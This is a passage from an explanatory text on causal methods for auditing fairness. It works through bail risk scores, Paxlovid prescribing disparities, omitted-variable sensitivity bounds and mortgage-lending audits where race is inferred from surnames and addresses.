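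The result does not depend on a complicated model, since a simple regression modelled on a widely used risk tool also had a disparity of 6.7 points, out of an unadjusted gap of 9.1. Ignoring detained defendants would have lowered the main estimate by only 1.2 points, so missing outcomes distorted this audit much less than they distorted the child welfare evaluations.

Judges' own decisions show a similar pattern. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, attribute about two thirds of the racial gap in actual release rates to discrimination. They needed only the extrapolation for $\mu$, because misconduct among the people a judge releases is on record.

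### The same tool can pass one test and fail the other

Plečko and Bareinboim's method works with any dataset that contains the relevant variables, but the causal diagram must be correct. Arnold and colleagues' method allows for judges acting on information that isn't in the data. It requires near-random assignment of cases to judges, judges who influence misconduct only through their release decisions, and enough lenient judges to make the extrapolation credible.

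The two measures also compare different groups of defendants. The direct effect of race compares defendants with the same record, while the other measure compares defendants with the same misconduct potential. Suppose that, because of heavier policing, Black defendants have on average one more past arrest than White defendants with the same misconduct potential. A tool that scores risk only by adding 5 points for each arrest has no direct effect of race, but it scores Black defendants an average of 5 points higher than White defendants with the same misconduct potential. Subtracting one arrest from every Black defendant's total closes that gap but creates a direct effect of −5 points, because Black defendants now score 5 points lower than White defendants with the same record.

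Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025) proposed this kind of adjustment in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*. In a linear risk score, the disparity is $\sum_k \Gamma_k\beta_k$, where $\beta_k$ is the weight on input $k$ and $\Gamma_k$ is the racial gap in that input among people with the same misconduct potential. They used the judges to estimate each $\Gamma_k$ and subtracted it from the input for Black defendants. In New York, a conventional model with 12 inputs gave Black defendants scores 2.5 percentage points higher than those of White defendants with the same potential, and the adjustment removed this disparity.

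The adjusted model's mean squared error was also 12.1% lower than the conventional model's. Arnold and colleagues call this a rare "free lunch", but the gain came from correcting for the missing outcomes of detained defendants. That correction alone lowered the error by about 12.5%, and removing the disparity raised it slightly. The adjusted model also uses race explicitly, which may amount to disparate treatment under American law.

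Neither approach avoids the problem of biased outcomes, which also affected re-referrals in Allegheny County. The New York measure of misconduct includes rearrest, so a disparity caused by policing could count as a legitimate difference in risk.

### Removing a trait's influence, or estimating what people deserve

Rehill's proposal uses the residuals from double machine learning to build a predictor rather than measure a gap. Cross-fitted models use protected traits such as race and gender to predict the outcome and every other input. A final model then predicts the outcome residuals from the input residuals. Adding the same constant to everyone's score returns the predictions to a familiar scale. The method requires protected traits and other inputs to have separate, additive effects on the outcome.

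Rehill tested the method on simulated job-performance ratings, where he could change a person's race and gender and see how the prediction changed. For people who were neither White nor male, a model that only omitted the protected traits predicted ratings 12.7 points lower on average than when the same people were changed to White men. With the residuals, the average difference was 0.4 points. In real data on law students, the method equalised average predicted grades across groups, which meant lowering women's predictions relative to men's.

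Rehill's method subtracts everything that race predicts, which goes further than the adjustment for New York. Suppose the total racial gap in past arrests is 1.5, of which 1 remains among people with the same misconduct potential. Rehill's method would subtract the full 1.5. At 5 points per arrest, Black defendants would then score 2.5 points lower than White defendants with the same potential. Arnold and colleagues regard this as a failure to remove discrimination. Rehill defends it by treating group differences as errors in measurement or modelling. He considers this the safest assumption because researchers have so often mistaken the effects of discrimination for innate differences. The choice between the two methods depends on whether the 9-point difference in misconduct rates in New York reflects how people behave or how the authorities treat them.

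Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, replace the observed decision with the one a person deserved, which they call the desert decision. Their measure of unfairness is the probability that the two differ. Nobody observes the deserved decision, so they rely on three main assumptions:

- Among people with the same relevant characteristics, the deserved decision does not depend on group.
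- Errors go in one direction. Nobody in the disadvantaged group receives a favourable decision they do not deserve, and nobody in the advantaged group misses one they do deserve.
- Some characteristic helps to predict the deserved decision but does not affect how often errors occur.

A hypothetical bank shows why this can be enough. It approves 30% of disadvantaged applicants with short employment histories and 60% of those with long ones. For advantaged applicants, the rates are 46% and 82%. These four rates determine four unknowns: the share of applicants who deserve a loan at each length of employment, and the error rate in each group. In this example, 40% of applicants with short histories and 80% of those with long ones deserve a loan. The bank refuses a quarter of the deserving disadvantaged applicants and approves a tenth of the undeserving advantaged ones.

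Zhang and colleagues estimate the overall degree of unfairness with an influence function and provide a sensitivity analysis for violations of the assumptions. In a bail court, the second assumption would mean that judges never release a Black defendant who deserved detention. The extrapolation across judges does not require this assumption, and a court could at least observe the quantity it estimates by releasing the defendant.

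## Covid-19 drugs: audits when doctors knew more than the records show

Paxlovid is an antiviral drug for people with Covid-19 who are at high risk of severe illness. American regulators cleared it on 22 December 2021. In *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024) asked whether doctors gave it equally often to White, Black and Asian patients who needed it. They used a national collection of health records from 76 centres and kept only eligible outpatients, 87,584 from before the drug was available and 77,412 from afterwards. In the later group, 12.7% of White patients, 8.1% of Black patients and 15.7% of Asian patients received Paxlovid.

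These rates are not enough to answer the question, because the groups may have differed in how ill they were. The auditors could adjust for only seven characteristics: age, diabetes, obesity, and any history of heart failure, heart attack, chronic lung disease or peripheral vascular disease. A doctor can also see how breathless a patient is, and may know whether the patient is vaccinated. If such factors influenced both the prescription and the outcome, unconfoundedness fails. The New York bail study avoided this problem because courts assigned judges almost at random. Nobody assigned Covid patients to doctors that way, so Byun and colleagues relied on records from before the drug existed.

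### What the earlier records add

Let $D=1$ if a patient receives Paxlovid, and $Y(0)=1$ if the patient would die without it. The target parameter in each racial group is $P(D=1 \mid Y(0)=1)$, which Byun and colleagues call the treatment rate among the needy. It is the true positive rate from the child welfare audits, with the doctor's decision in place of the model's flag.

In Allegheny County, the auditors could observe $Y(0)$ only for families whom screeners had chosen not to investigate. But before Paxlovid became available, every Covid-19 patient's outcome was $Y(0)$. Auditors can therefore use the earlier records to estimate $r(X)$, the risk of death without the drug for patients with characteristics $X$, and the later records to estimate $m(X)$, the probability that such patients receive it. The method doesn't use the later patients' outcomes.

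Neither set of records shows whether the treated patients were the ones who would have died. Suppose 100 patients look identical in the records, 90 of them would die without the drug, and doctors treat 50. At most 10 of those 50 would have survived anyway, so the doctors treated at least 40 of the 90 and at most 50. The treatment rate among the needy is between 44% and 56%, however the doctors chose. This is partial identification, meaning that the data and assumptions fix only a range for the target parameter. In general,

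$$\max\left\{0,\ \frac{m(X)+r(X)-1}{r(X)}\right\} \le P(D=1 \mid Y(0)=1, X) \le \min\left\{1,\ \frac{m(X)}{r(X)}\right\}.$$

The auditor then averages these limits over the characteristics of patients who would die. Working out the limits separately for each type of patient can narrow the range considerably, as in this invented example:

| | Patients | Would die without the drug | Treated | Treated among those who would die |
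|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frail | 100 | 90 | 60 | 50 to 60 |
| Robust | 100 | 10 | 20 | 0 to 10 |
| Both, using the rows above | 200 | 100 | 80 | 50 to 70 |
| Both, ignoring frailty | 200 | 100 | 80 | 0 to 80 |

### Estimating the limits

The method has three nuisance functions, $r(X)$, $m(X)$ and $b(X)$, where $b(X)$ is the probability that a patient with characteristics $X$ comes from the earlier period. Byun and colleagues fitted all three with logistic regression, using five-fold cross-fitting.

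To estimate the upper limit, the auditor adds up a contribution from each earlier patient and divides the total by the number of earlier deaths. A patient contributes $\hat m(X)$ if $\hat m(X)$ is below $\hat r(X)$. Otherwise, the limit for such patients is 100%, and each contributes 1 if they died and 0 if they did not. In the example, the frail patients contribute 60 and the robust ones 10, so the upper limit is 70/100.

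The orthogonal correction comes from later patients for whom $\hat m(X)$ is below $\hat r(X)$. Each adds $D-\hat m(X)$, weighted by $\hat b(X)/(1-\hat b(X))$, the number of earlier patients per later patient of the same type. The remaining bias depends on the product of the errors in $\hat m$ and $\hat b$, as in other DML estimates.

If $m(X)$ and $r(X)$ are nearly equal for many patients, small errors in the models will often lead the auditor to apply the wrong one of the two rules. The theory therefore assumes that near-ties are uncommon, so wrong choices are rare. Each wrong choice also causes little error because the two limits are close together. In simulations with 4,000 to 20,000 people, the corrected limits contained the true rate more often than the uncorrected ones.

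### The results for Paxlovid

Without further assumptions, the range for Paxlovid is uninformative. Of the earlier White patients, 1.2% died, and doctors treated 12.7% of the later White patients, so doctors could have treated everyone who would have died without the drug, or none of them. The range is informative only when many patients need the treatment.

Byun and colleagues therefore limited how much doctors' extra knowledge could matter. Among patients with the same recorded characteristics, let $p_1$ be the treatment rate of those who would die and $p_0$ the rate of those who would survive. The auditor assumes that $p_0/p_1$ lies between $1/\gamma$ and $\gamma$. With $\gamma=1$, the doctors knew nothing relevant beyond the records. Since $m = r p_1 + (1-r)p_0$,

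$$\frac{m}{r+\gamma(1-r)} \le p_1 \le \frac{m}{r+(1-r)/\gamma}.$$

When deaths are rare, this is roughly the range from $m/\gamma$ to $\gamma m$. The last row below applies the formula to the overall rates with $\gamma=1.1$, without adjusting for patients' characteristics or accounting for sampling error.

| | White | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death rate before the drug | 1.2% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
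| Treatment rate afterwards | 12.7% | 8.1% | 15.7% |
| Treatment rate among those who would die | 11.6% to 14.0% | 7.4% to 8.9% | 14.3% to 17.2% |

By this rough calculation, the ranges for Black and White patients would meet at a $\gamma$ of about 1.26. In the published analysis, which accounts for patients' characteristics and sampling error, the ranges for Black and White patients do not overlap up to $\gamma=1.11$, and those for Black and Asian patients do not overlap up to $\gamma=1.21$. Within those limits, Black patients who would have died without Paxlovid were less likely to receive it than White or Asian patients who would have died without it.

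A $\gamma$ of 1.11 is small, since a good doctor might be far more than 11% more likely to treat the patients in most danger. But good judgement alone would not explain the gap, because if doctors favoured the sickest patients equally in every group, the treatment rate among patients in need would rise by about the same factor everywhere, leaving the ratio between groups unchanged. To close the gap, doctors' extra knowledge would have to raise the treatment rate of Black patients in need and lower that of White patients in need. At the published threshold, these two adjustments differ by a factor of $1.11^2$, or about 1.23.

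To judge whether such values are plausible, Byun and colleagues compared each later patient's predicted probability of treatment with and without diabetes. The ratio never exceeded 1.09. They conclude that a hidden factor would have to be more influential than diabetes to explain the disparities. For Black and White patients, however, the value of 1.11 is only slightly above 1.09, and doctors may know several things that the records lack. Two hidden factors as strong as diabetes could produce a $\gamma$ of $1.09^2$, or 1.19, if their effects multiply. That is above 1.11 but below 1.21.

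The result could also reflect differences between clinics rather than doctors' decisions. The seven characteristics do not include the clinic, and Black patients may have attended clinics that prescribed less Paxlovid to everyone.

### Were the earlier patients comparable?

The method assumes that patients with the same characteristics had the same risk without the drug in both periods. It also assumes that, within each racial group, the patients who would die had the same mix of characteristics in both periods. Both assumptions are in doubt for Covid-19 because the Omicron variant was spreading as Paxlovid arrived, and more people had immunity from vaccines or earlier infections.

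A general fall in risk hardly affects the Paxlovid result. If Black patients' death rate were half as high, the upper limit in the table would rise by only about a hundredth of a percentage point, because the formula depends almost entirely on $m$ when deaths are rare. For the invented frail patients, halving the risk from 90% to 45% would widen the range from 56–67% to 11–100%, which is too wide to be useful.

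A change in who would die matters more. Suppose doctors treat 10% of older Black patients and 6% of younger ones. If older patients' share of those who would die rises from 60% to 80%, the treatment rate among the needy rises from 8.4% to 9.2%. That increase is almost as large as the effect of a $\gamma$ of 1.1, although part of it would cancel if every group changed in the same way.

An auditor can test the two assumptions together. Among patients who would die, the share with characteristics $x$ is proportional to $r(x)$ times the number of such patients. If neither the risks nor the shares changed, the mix of all patients within each racial group must also have stayed the same. In that case $b(X)$, which the auditor has already fitted, should be constant within each group. If it predicts the period better than chance for held-out patients of one race, at least one assumption is false.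 The published description of the sample doesn't include this comparison.

If the mix of patients changed but the risks did not, the auditor could average over the later patients instead, weighting each by $\hat r(X)$. The test would not detect unrecorded changes, such as rising vaccination rates, and the weighting would not correct for them.

### Omitted-variable bounds

Few audits have records from a time when nobody received the treatment. A more general tool applies to many DML estimates. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, worked out how far an estimate would move if the analyst could add the missing variables. Let $g$ be the outcome regression and $\alpha$ the Riesz representer with those variables included, and let $g_s$, $\alpha_s$ and $\theta_s$ be the versions without them. Then

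$$\theta-\theta_s = E[(g-g_s)(\alpha-\alpha_s)].$$

This is the same kind of product as the DML bias from imperfect models, except that a larger sample does not shrink these errors. In the partially linear model, it becomes

$$|\theta-\theta_s| = |\rho|\,\sqrt{R_Y^2\,\frac{R_D^2}{1-R_D^2}}\;S.$$

The auditor must supply two measures of strength:

- $R_Y^2$ is the share of the remaining variation in the outcome that the hidden variables would explain, after accounting for the treatment and the recorded characteristics.
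- $R_D^2$ is the share of the remaining variation in the treatment that they would explain, after accounting for the recorded characteristics.

The data determine $S$, the standard deviation of the outcome residuals divided by that of the treatment residuals. The correlation $\rho$ measures how closely the errors in the two functions match. Setting $\rho$ to 1 gives the worst case, but it can be zero even for a very strong hidden variable. For example, if $U$ is standard normal, $D=U^2$ and $Y=\theta D+U$, then $U$ explains all the remaining variation in both equations, yet omitting it causes no bias.

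Suppose an auditor finds an interest-rate gap of 0.4 points between two groups of borrowers. The standard deviation of the residuals is 1 point for interest rates and 0.4 for group membership, so $S$ is 2.5. A missing characteristic that explains 10% of the remaining variation in rates and 5% of that in group membership could move the gap by at most $2.5\sqrt{0.10 \times 0.05/0.95}$, or 0.18 points. Controlling for it would leave a gap between 0.22 and 0.58 points. This interpretation doesn't assume that group membership causes anything.

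The robustness value is the smallest value that, used for both $R_Y^2$ and $R_D^2$, could bring the estimate to zero. Here it is about 15%. A stricter version uses the confidence limit instead of the estimate. The software package *confoundvis* (2026) calculates both versions from the cross-fitted residuals.

For an average treatment effect with a yes-or-no treatment, $R_D^2$ measures the gain in average precision, where precision is $1/[m(1-m)]$. If everyone appears to have a 50% chance of treatment, the precision is 4. If a hidden variable shows that half have a 60% chance and half a 40% chance, the average precision rises to 4.17. $R_D^2$ is then $1-4/4.17$, or 4%.

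### A worked reading: employers' contributions

Chernozhukov and colleagues applied the bounds to the effect of 401(k) eligibility on savings. Many employers add to employees' 401(k) contributions, often up to 5% of salary. The data do not include these payments or the features of the companies that make them. If those features affect both eligibility and savings, the earlier estimates are biased.

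The researchers estimated the strength of this confounder from how the plans work. They calculated that three years of maximum employer contributions could explain another 3% of the total variation in assets. The recorded variables already explain 28%, leaving 72% unexplained, so $R_Y^2$ is 3/72, or about 4%. They also assumed that the companies' features could explain another 2.5% of the variation in eligibility, on top of the 11.4% already explained, which makes $R_D^2$ about 3%.

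| Dollars | Partially linear model | Average treatment effect |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 9,002 | 7,949 |
| Largest bias in this scenario | 4,196 | 4,516 |
| Range for the effect | 4,808 to 13,196 | 3,452 to 12,460 |
| Range including sampling error | 2,497 to 15,582 | 1,383 to 14,630 |
| Robustness value, using the confidence limit | 5.4% | 4.5% |

The effect remains positive in this scenario, but it could be about half as large as the original estimate. A robustness value of 5.4% means that hidden variables weaker than 5.4% on both measures could not bring the confidence limit to zero. An auditor should not read this value as a probability.

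The analyst can also use a recorded variable as a benchmark by removing it, refitting both models and measuring how much worse they fit. For example, if removing income raised the unexplained share of the variation in assets from 72% to 80%, a hidden variable as strong as income would have an $R_Y^2$ of $80/72-1$, or 11%. In the actual data, a confounder as strong as income could overturn the result, but one a quarter as strong could not. Chernozhukov and colleagues consider it implausible that unrecorded company features matter as much as income. No recorded variable had a $|\rho|$ above 1/2. Using 1/2 instead of 1 raises the lower limit in the employer-contribution scenario from $2,497 to about $4,600.

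These measures concern averages, whereas the $\gamma$ in the Paxlovid audit must hold for every type of patient. Such worst-case limits can be far too strict. In one example, a normally distributed hidden factor has a very weak influence on treatment, with an $R_D^2$ of 0.25%, but the largest possible change in the odds of treatment is infinite because a few people have extreme values. However, a limit on individual odds may be easier to explain to a doctor or a court. *A sensitivity analysis for the average derivative effect* (Zhang, 2025) extends the worst-case approach to continuous treatments, such as income, and derives separate bounds for yes-or-no outcomes. The average-based bounds don't use the fact that such outcomes can only be 0 or 1.

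### Can recorded variables stand in for unrecorded ones?

A weakness of benchmarking is that the hidden variables may not resemble the recorded ones. The Paxlovid data record age and long-term conditions but omit variables such as current symptoms. Knowing how strongly diabetes affects prescriptions does little to show how strongly a patient's breathing affects them. *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) warns that benchmarks cannot rule out confounding. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) adds that leaving out a covariate and recalculating the strength measures can itself give misleading values.

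Young and Dillon (2026), in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, tested the bounds in a case where an experiment had measured the true effect. Microsoft had switched on a new Windows feature for a random set of users, while other users chose it for themselves. For the outcome that the feature targeted, the best estimates from the voluntary users showed a 54% fall, compared with 43% in the experiment, an error of 11 percentage points. The sensitivity analysis did not indicate an error that large. The robustness value was 74.8%, and a hidden confounder modelled on total device use, the strongest recorded confounder for another outcome, would have moved the estimate by only about 1 percentage point.

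For that other outcome, a general measure of performance, the estimate matched the experiment but looked fragile, with a robustness value of 1.31% even when $\rho$ was set to 0.5. Robustness values depend heavily on the size of the effect, because a large effect is harder to reduce to zero than a small one, whether or not the estimate is accurate.

Defenders of sensitivity analysis usually reply that it is meant to show how strong a hidden factor must be to overturn a result, so that people who know the subject can argue about a specific number, not to prove that confounding is absent. The Windows analysis did correctly find that the feature had a large negative effect. Young and Dillon recommend testing whether confounding could move an estimate past other important values, such as the cost of a treatment, and checking how well the recorded variables predict the outcome. Among users who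 had the feature, their own variables predicted the targeted outcome barely better than chance, a sign that the benchmarks were weak.

This reply is more convincing when the benchmark comes from knowledge of the hidden factor, as with employers' contributions. *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) offers another option for before-and-after studies, such as the evaluation of Allegheny County's tool. The analyst can assume that confounding after a policy change is no stronger than that visible in the periods before it. When nobody knows which recorded variable is the right comparison, *Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Unobserved Confounding with Survival Outcomes* (2025) suggests removing groups of variables to find how large a typical group must be before its strength exceeds the robustness value.

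In the Paxlovid audit, the comparison with diabetes is too weak to show whether doctors' extra knowledge explains the gap between Black and White patients. The threshold of 1.11 is still useful to anyone with better records. A hospital that recorded symptoms and vaccinations could measure how much they affected its doctors' prescribing, and whether the effect differed between Black and White patients.

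## Mortgage lending: audits when race is not recorded

Unlike the Paxlovid auditors, who knew each patient's race, auditors of American lending often have no record of the applicants' race. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), generally bars lenders from collecting it for credit cards, car loans and other non-mortgage credit. Federal law does require mortgage lenders to collect and report race, so researchers use mortgage data to test methods that work when race is not recorded. Health insurers may ask about race, but *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) notes that collecting the answers is expensive and that many people withhold them for fear of discrimination.

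### Predicting race from a surname and an address

The usual substitute is a prediction. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) starts from a census list that gives the racial make-up of each common surname, then updates it with the person's address:

$$P(\text{race} \mid \text{surname and area}) \propto P(\text{race} \mid \text{surname}) \times P(\text{area} \mid \text{race}).$$

The symbol $\propto$ means "is proportional to". The analyst calculates the product for each race, then rescales the products so they add up to 1. Suppose 60% of people with a given surname are Black and 40% are White, and an applicant's district is home to 4 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 White Americans. The products are in the ratio 2.4 to 0.4, so the applicant has an 86% probability of being Black.

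The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each racial group. The assumption fails when relatives live near each other and when the racial categories are broad. For the second case, McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, give the example of an Asian American named Gupta, who is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States.

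The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, used BISG to predict borrowers' race in a case against Ally Bank over car loans, which the bank settled for $98 million in 2013. Critics questioned whether predicted race could support a penalty of that size, and studies of mortgage data suggested that the method exaggerated disparities.

### From predictions to disparities

An auditor can estimate a disparity from the predictions in two common ways. Thresholding assigns a person to a group if the probability is high enough, and discards people with no clear prediction. Weighting splits each person between the groups, so an applicant with an 86% probability of being Black counts as 0.86 of a Black applicant and 0.14 of a White one.

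Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, used an invented city with two neighbourhoods to show what can go wrong. Group A has 70 applicants in the high-income neighbourhood and 30 in the low-income one, and Group B has the reverse. The auditor knows only where people live, so thresholding labels everyone in the high-income neighbourhood as A and everyone else as B. The first two policies below come from the paper, and the third is another invented case.

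| Lending policy | True gap (points) | Thresholding | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone in the high-income neighbourhood and nobody in the other | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Approve 70% of A and 80% of B in the high-income neighbourhood, 20% and 30% in the other | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| Approve 80% of A and 40% of B in both | 40 | 16 | 6 |

Under the first policy, thresholding counts the 30 approved members of B as members of A, and the 30 refused members of A as members of B. Both errors widen the measured gap. Under the third policy, place makes no difference to approval, so mixing the groups only makes the measured gap smaller than the real one.

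Weighting is easier to analyse because its error depends only on differences between people with the same proxy value. If $q$ is the share of A among those people and $d$ is A's approval rate minus B's, the weighted gap differs from the true gap by

$$-E[q(1-q)\,d]\left(\frac{1}{P(A)}+\frac{1}{P(B)}\right).$$

For the third policy this is $-0.21 \times 0.4 \times 4 \approx -0.34$, so weighting misses about 34 of the 40 points. Weighting is exact for the first policy, where neighbours have the same approval rate regardless of group.

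Chen and colleagues then compared both methods with self-reported race in about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, using the census tract as the only proxy. Thresholding overstated the gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and weighting understated them. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants discarded from 6.5% to 63% and made the overstatement worse. But a low threshold doesn't reliably fix the problem, because its smaller error came from two biases that happened to offset each other.

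Regression audits have the same weakness. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) predicted race for 1.85 million North Carolina voters from their full names and addresses. Of the voters who described themselves as Black, the method labelled 65% as Black and 32% as White. The researchers matched each voter to the average car-insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and gender in the same ZIP code. With self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than White voters'. Misclassification alone would have shrunk this gap to $1.71, but the regression on predicted race gave $3.42. Both the prediction errors and the premiums varied with the ZIP code's racial make-up and income, much as in the first lending policy. Controlling for age, gender and local economic conditions lowered both estimates, but the gap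 was still larger with predicted race ($2.27) than with self-reported race ($1.74).

*STRATA* (2025) cites research by Greenwald and co-authors in which proxy errors biased the approval gap in small-business lending by up to 43%.

### What two separate datasets can establish

Kallus and colleagues consider an auditor with two datasets. One links proxies for race, such as surname and ZIP code, to loan decisions, and the other, such as the census, links the same proxies to race. Neither dataset contains both race and loan decisions, and the auditor cannot match individuals across the two.

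Under the second lending policy, the auditor knows that 70 of the 100 applicants in the high-income neighbourhood belong to A and that the bank approved 73 applicants in total. The bank refused only 27 people, so it must have approved between 43 and 70 members of A. In the low-income neighbourhood, 30 applicants belong to A and the bank approved 27 applicants in total, so it could have approved between 0 and 27 members of A.

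Across all the neighbourhoods, the bank approved between 43 and 97 of the 100 members of A. It approved 100 people in all, so it approved 57 members of B in the first case and 3 in the second. The gap therefore lies between −14 and 94 points. That range includes the true gap of 10 points, but also the wrong answers from thresholding and weighting.

A better proxy narrows the range. Suppose the auditor also knows surnames, which fall into two types:

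| Neighbourhood | Surname type | Applicants | Members of A | Approved | Approved members of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Mostly A | 60 | 57 | 42 | 39 to 42 |
| High income | Mostly B | 40 | 13 | 31 | 4 to 13 |
| Low income | Mostly A | 40 | 27 | 9 | 0 to 9 |
| Low income | Mostly B | 60 | 3 | 18 | 0 to 3 |
| Total | | 200 | 100 | 100 | 43 to 67 |

The gap is now between −14 and 34 points. The auditor still cannot tell which group the bank favours, but can rule out a gap of 46 points.

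In general, let $Z$ be the proxies, $p(Z)$ the share of applicants with those proxies whom the lender approves, and $q(Z)$ the share who belong to A. The share who are both approved and in A satisfies

$$\max\{0,\ p(Z)+q(Z)-1\} \le P(\text{approved and in A} \mid Z) \le \min\{p(Z),\ q(Z)\}.$$

Averaging each side over $Z$ and dividing by A's overall share gives the limits on A's approval rate. With two groups, A's rate is highest when B's is lowest, and vice versa, so the gap can reach both ends of its range. The range is as narrow as the data allow, because each value in it is produced by some way of filling in the missing links. It narrows to one number only if, for every value of $Z$, the proxies perfectly predict either the group or the decision.

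This is the same counting argument as in the Paxlovid audit, except that race is missing instead of the outcome. With three or more racial groups, the gaps constrain one another, and Kallus and colleagues use linear programming to find which combinations of gaps are possible.

### Confidence intervals for the ends of the range

The auditor has to estimate $p$ and $q$, which are the nuisance functions here. To keep their errors out of the result, Kallus and colleagues add corrections to each limit. Let $D$ be 1 for an approved applicant, let $G$ be 1 for a member of A, and let $L(Z)$ be 1 where $p(Z)+q(Z)$ exceeds 1 and 0 elsewhere. The lower limit on A's approval rate is

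$$\frac{1}{P(G=1)}\Big\{E\big[L(Z)\,(p(Z)+q(Z)-1)\big] + E_{\text{dec}}\big[L(Z)\,(D-p(Z))\big] + E_{\text{race}}\big[L(Z)\,(G-q(Z))\big]\Big\},$$

where $E_{\text{dec}}$ is an average over the dataset of decisions and $E_{\text{race}}$ an average over the dataset of race. Neither correction needs a person whose race and loan decision are both on record.

Suppose the model for $p$ is 3 points too high for some type of applicant. The first average is then 3 points too high for that type, and the correction from actual decisions subtracts 3 points. $L$ may still be set wrongly where $p+q$ is close to 1, but as with the Paxlovid limits, this matters little if near-ties are rare. The bias is then of the order of the squared model error, so model errors that shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$ are small enough.

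Cross-fitting works as before, except that the auditor splits both datasets into folds. The 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimated lower end of the range to 1.96 standard errors above the estimated upper end. In large samples, it covers the whole true range at least 95% of the time. More data shrink the standard errors but not the range itself.

The method also assumes that the two datasets describe the same population, but the census covers residents rather than loan applicants. If 30% of residents with a given surname and address are Black but only 20% of the applicants are, $q$ is wrong, and an auditor could not detect the error from either dataset.

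### Mortgages and warfarin

Kallus and colleagues tested the bounds on the same 2011–2012 mortgage records, limited to White, Black, and Asian and Pacific Islander applicants with incomes up to $100,000. They drew 14,903 applications for the dataset containing lending decisions and used all the records in this population for the dataset containing race. They used county, income, or both as proxies for race. The public file has no surnames, so the study did not test BISG. It also has no repayment data, so the study covers only approval gaps.

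Every range contained both the true gap and zero. Kallus and colleagues plot the ranges and true gaps without giving the numbers, and describe the ranges as fairly wide. Sampling error added little to their width. County predicted race better than income did, and using both was barely better than using county alone.

The formula shows why such proxies fail. If a lender approves 75% of applicants in a county where 10% are Black, the data are consistent with any approval rate for Black applicants from 0% to 100%. At that overall approval rate, the lower limit rises above zero only where more than 25% of applicants are Black, and the upper limit falls below 100% only where more than 75% are.

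The researchers learned slightly more by assuming that, among applicants with the same decision, the racial mix changes only gradually with income. They imposed the smoothest pattern that the data did not contradict. Under this assumption, with income as the proxy, White applicants were approved at a higher rate than Black applicants or at about the same rate. Even this strong version of the assumption left unclear how large that gap was and whether White or Asian applicants had the higher approval rate.

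The other case study, on dosing the blood thinner warfarin, had much better proxies. The correct dose varies widely between patients. The data covered 4,891 White, Black and Asian patients, and doctors had found each patient's best dose by adjusting it over several weeks. Kallus and colleagues fitted a linear regression that recommended a high dose, above 35 milligrams a week, when it predicted that a patient needed one. They split the patients at random into two datasets, one recording dose and the other recording race. They examined disparities in the true positive rate, which is the share of patients needing a high dose for whom the algorithm recommended it.

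The bounds on this rate depend on how many of the group's members the algorithm could have correctly identified and how many it could have missed. Suppose 100 patients have the same genes, and 70 belong to one racial group. The algorithm correctly recommends a high dose for 60 of the 100 and misses 20 others who need it. Only 30 patients are outside the group, so the group must include at least 30 of the 60 and could include all of them. It could also include anywhere from 0 to 20 of the missed patients. Its true positive rate is therefore between 60% (30/50) and 100% (60/60).

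| Proxies | What the ranges established |
|---|---|
| Current medicines | Direction unclear for Black patients against the rest and for White patients against the rest |
| Two genes that affect the dose | Lower true positive rate for Asian patients than for the rest |
| Genes and medicines | Also a higher rate for Black patients than for the rest, and a clearer size for the gap between White and Asian patients |

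No set of proxies was enough to determine the direction of the gap between White and Black patients. Genes worked well as proxies because they predict both race and the right dose, and the algorithm used them as inputs. An auditor of a lending algorithm could likewise use its inputs as proxies, since they would predict its decisions almost perfectly. But the auditor would need a second dataset linking those inputs to race, and the census doesn't record credit scores.

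### Assumptions that give a single estimate

McCartan and colleagues' method, Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE), gives a single estimate rather than a range. To get it, they assume that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same race, place and other recorded characteristics. Weighting instead requires that race be unrelated to the outcome among people with the same surname, place and other recorded characteristics.

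The two assumptions can give very different answers from the same data. In an invented neighbourhood, 100 applicants have a surname that is 90% Black and 10% White, and the lender approves 44 of them. Another 100 have a surname that is 10% Black and 90% White, and the lender approves 76. If surname makes no difference within a race, the approval rates $b$ for Black applicants and $w$ for White applicants must satisfy

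$$0.9b+0.1w=0.44, \qquad 0.1b+0.9w=0.76,$$

which gives $b=40\%$ and $w=80\%$.

| Assumption | Gap between White and Black approval rates |
|---|---|
| None | 12 to 52 points |
| Race makes no difference among people with the same surname | 26 points |
| Surname makes no difference among people of the same race | 40 points |

With thousands of surnames, there are far more equations than unknowns, and usually no set of rates satisfies all of them exactly. BIRDiE therefore fits a statistical model that also keeps every rate between 0 and 100%.

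The weighting assumption is hard to defend for lending because it implies that Black and White neighbours with the same surname have the same chance of a loan, although their incomes, savings and credit histories may differ. It is reasonable if the proxies include everything that the lender used. The surname assumption allows race to affect the decision in any way except through the name itself, so it fails if loan officers guess race from surnames. In the example, if they reacted only to surnames, the true gap would be 26 points and BIRDiE would overstate it by 14 points. The assumption can also fail when surnames reveal national origin within a broad category such as "Asian".

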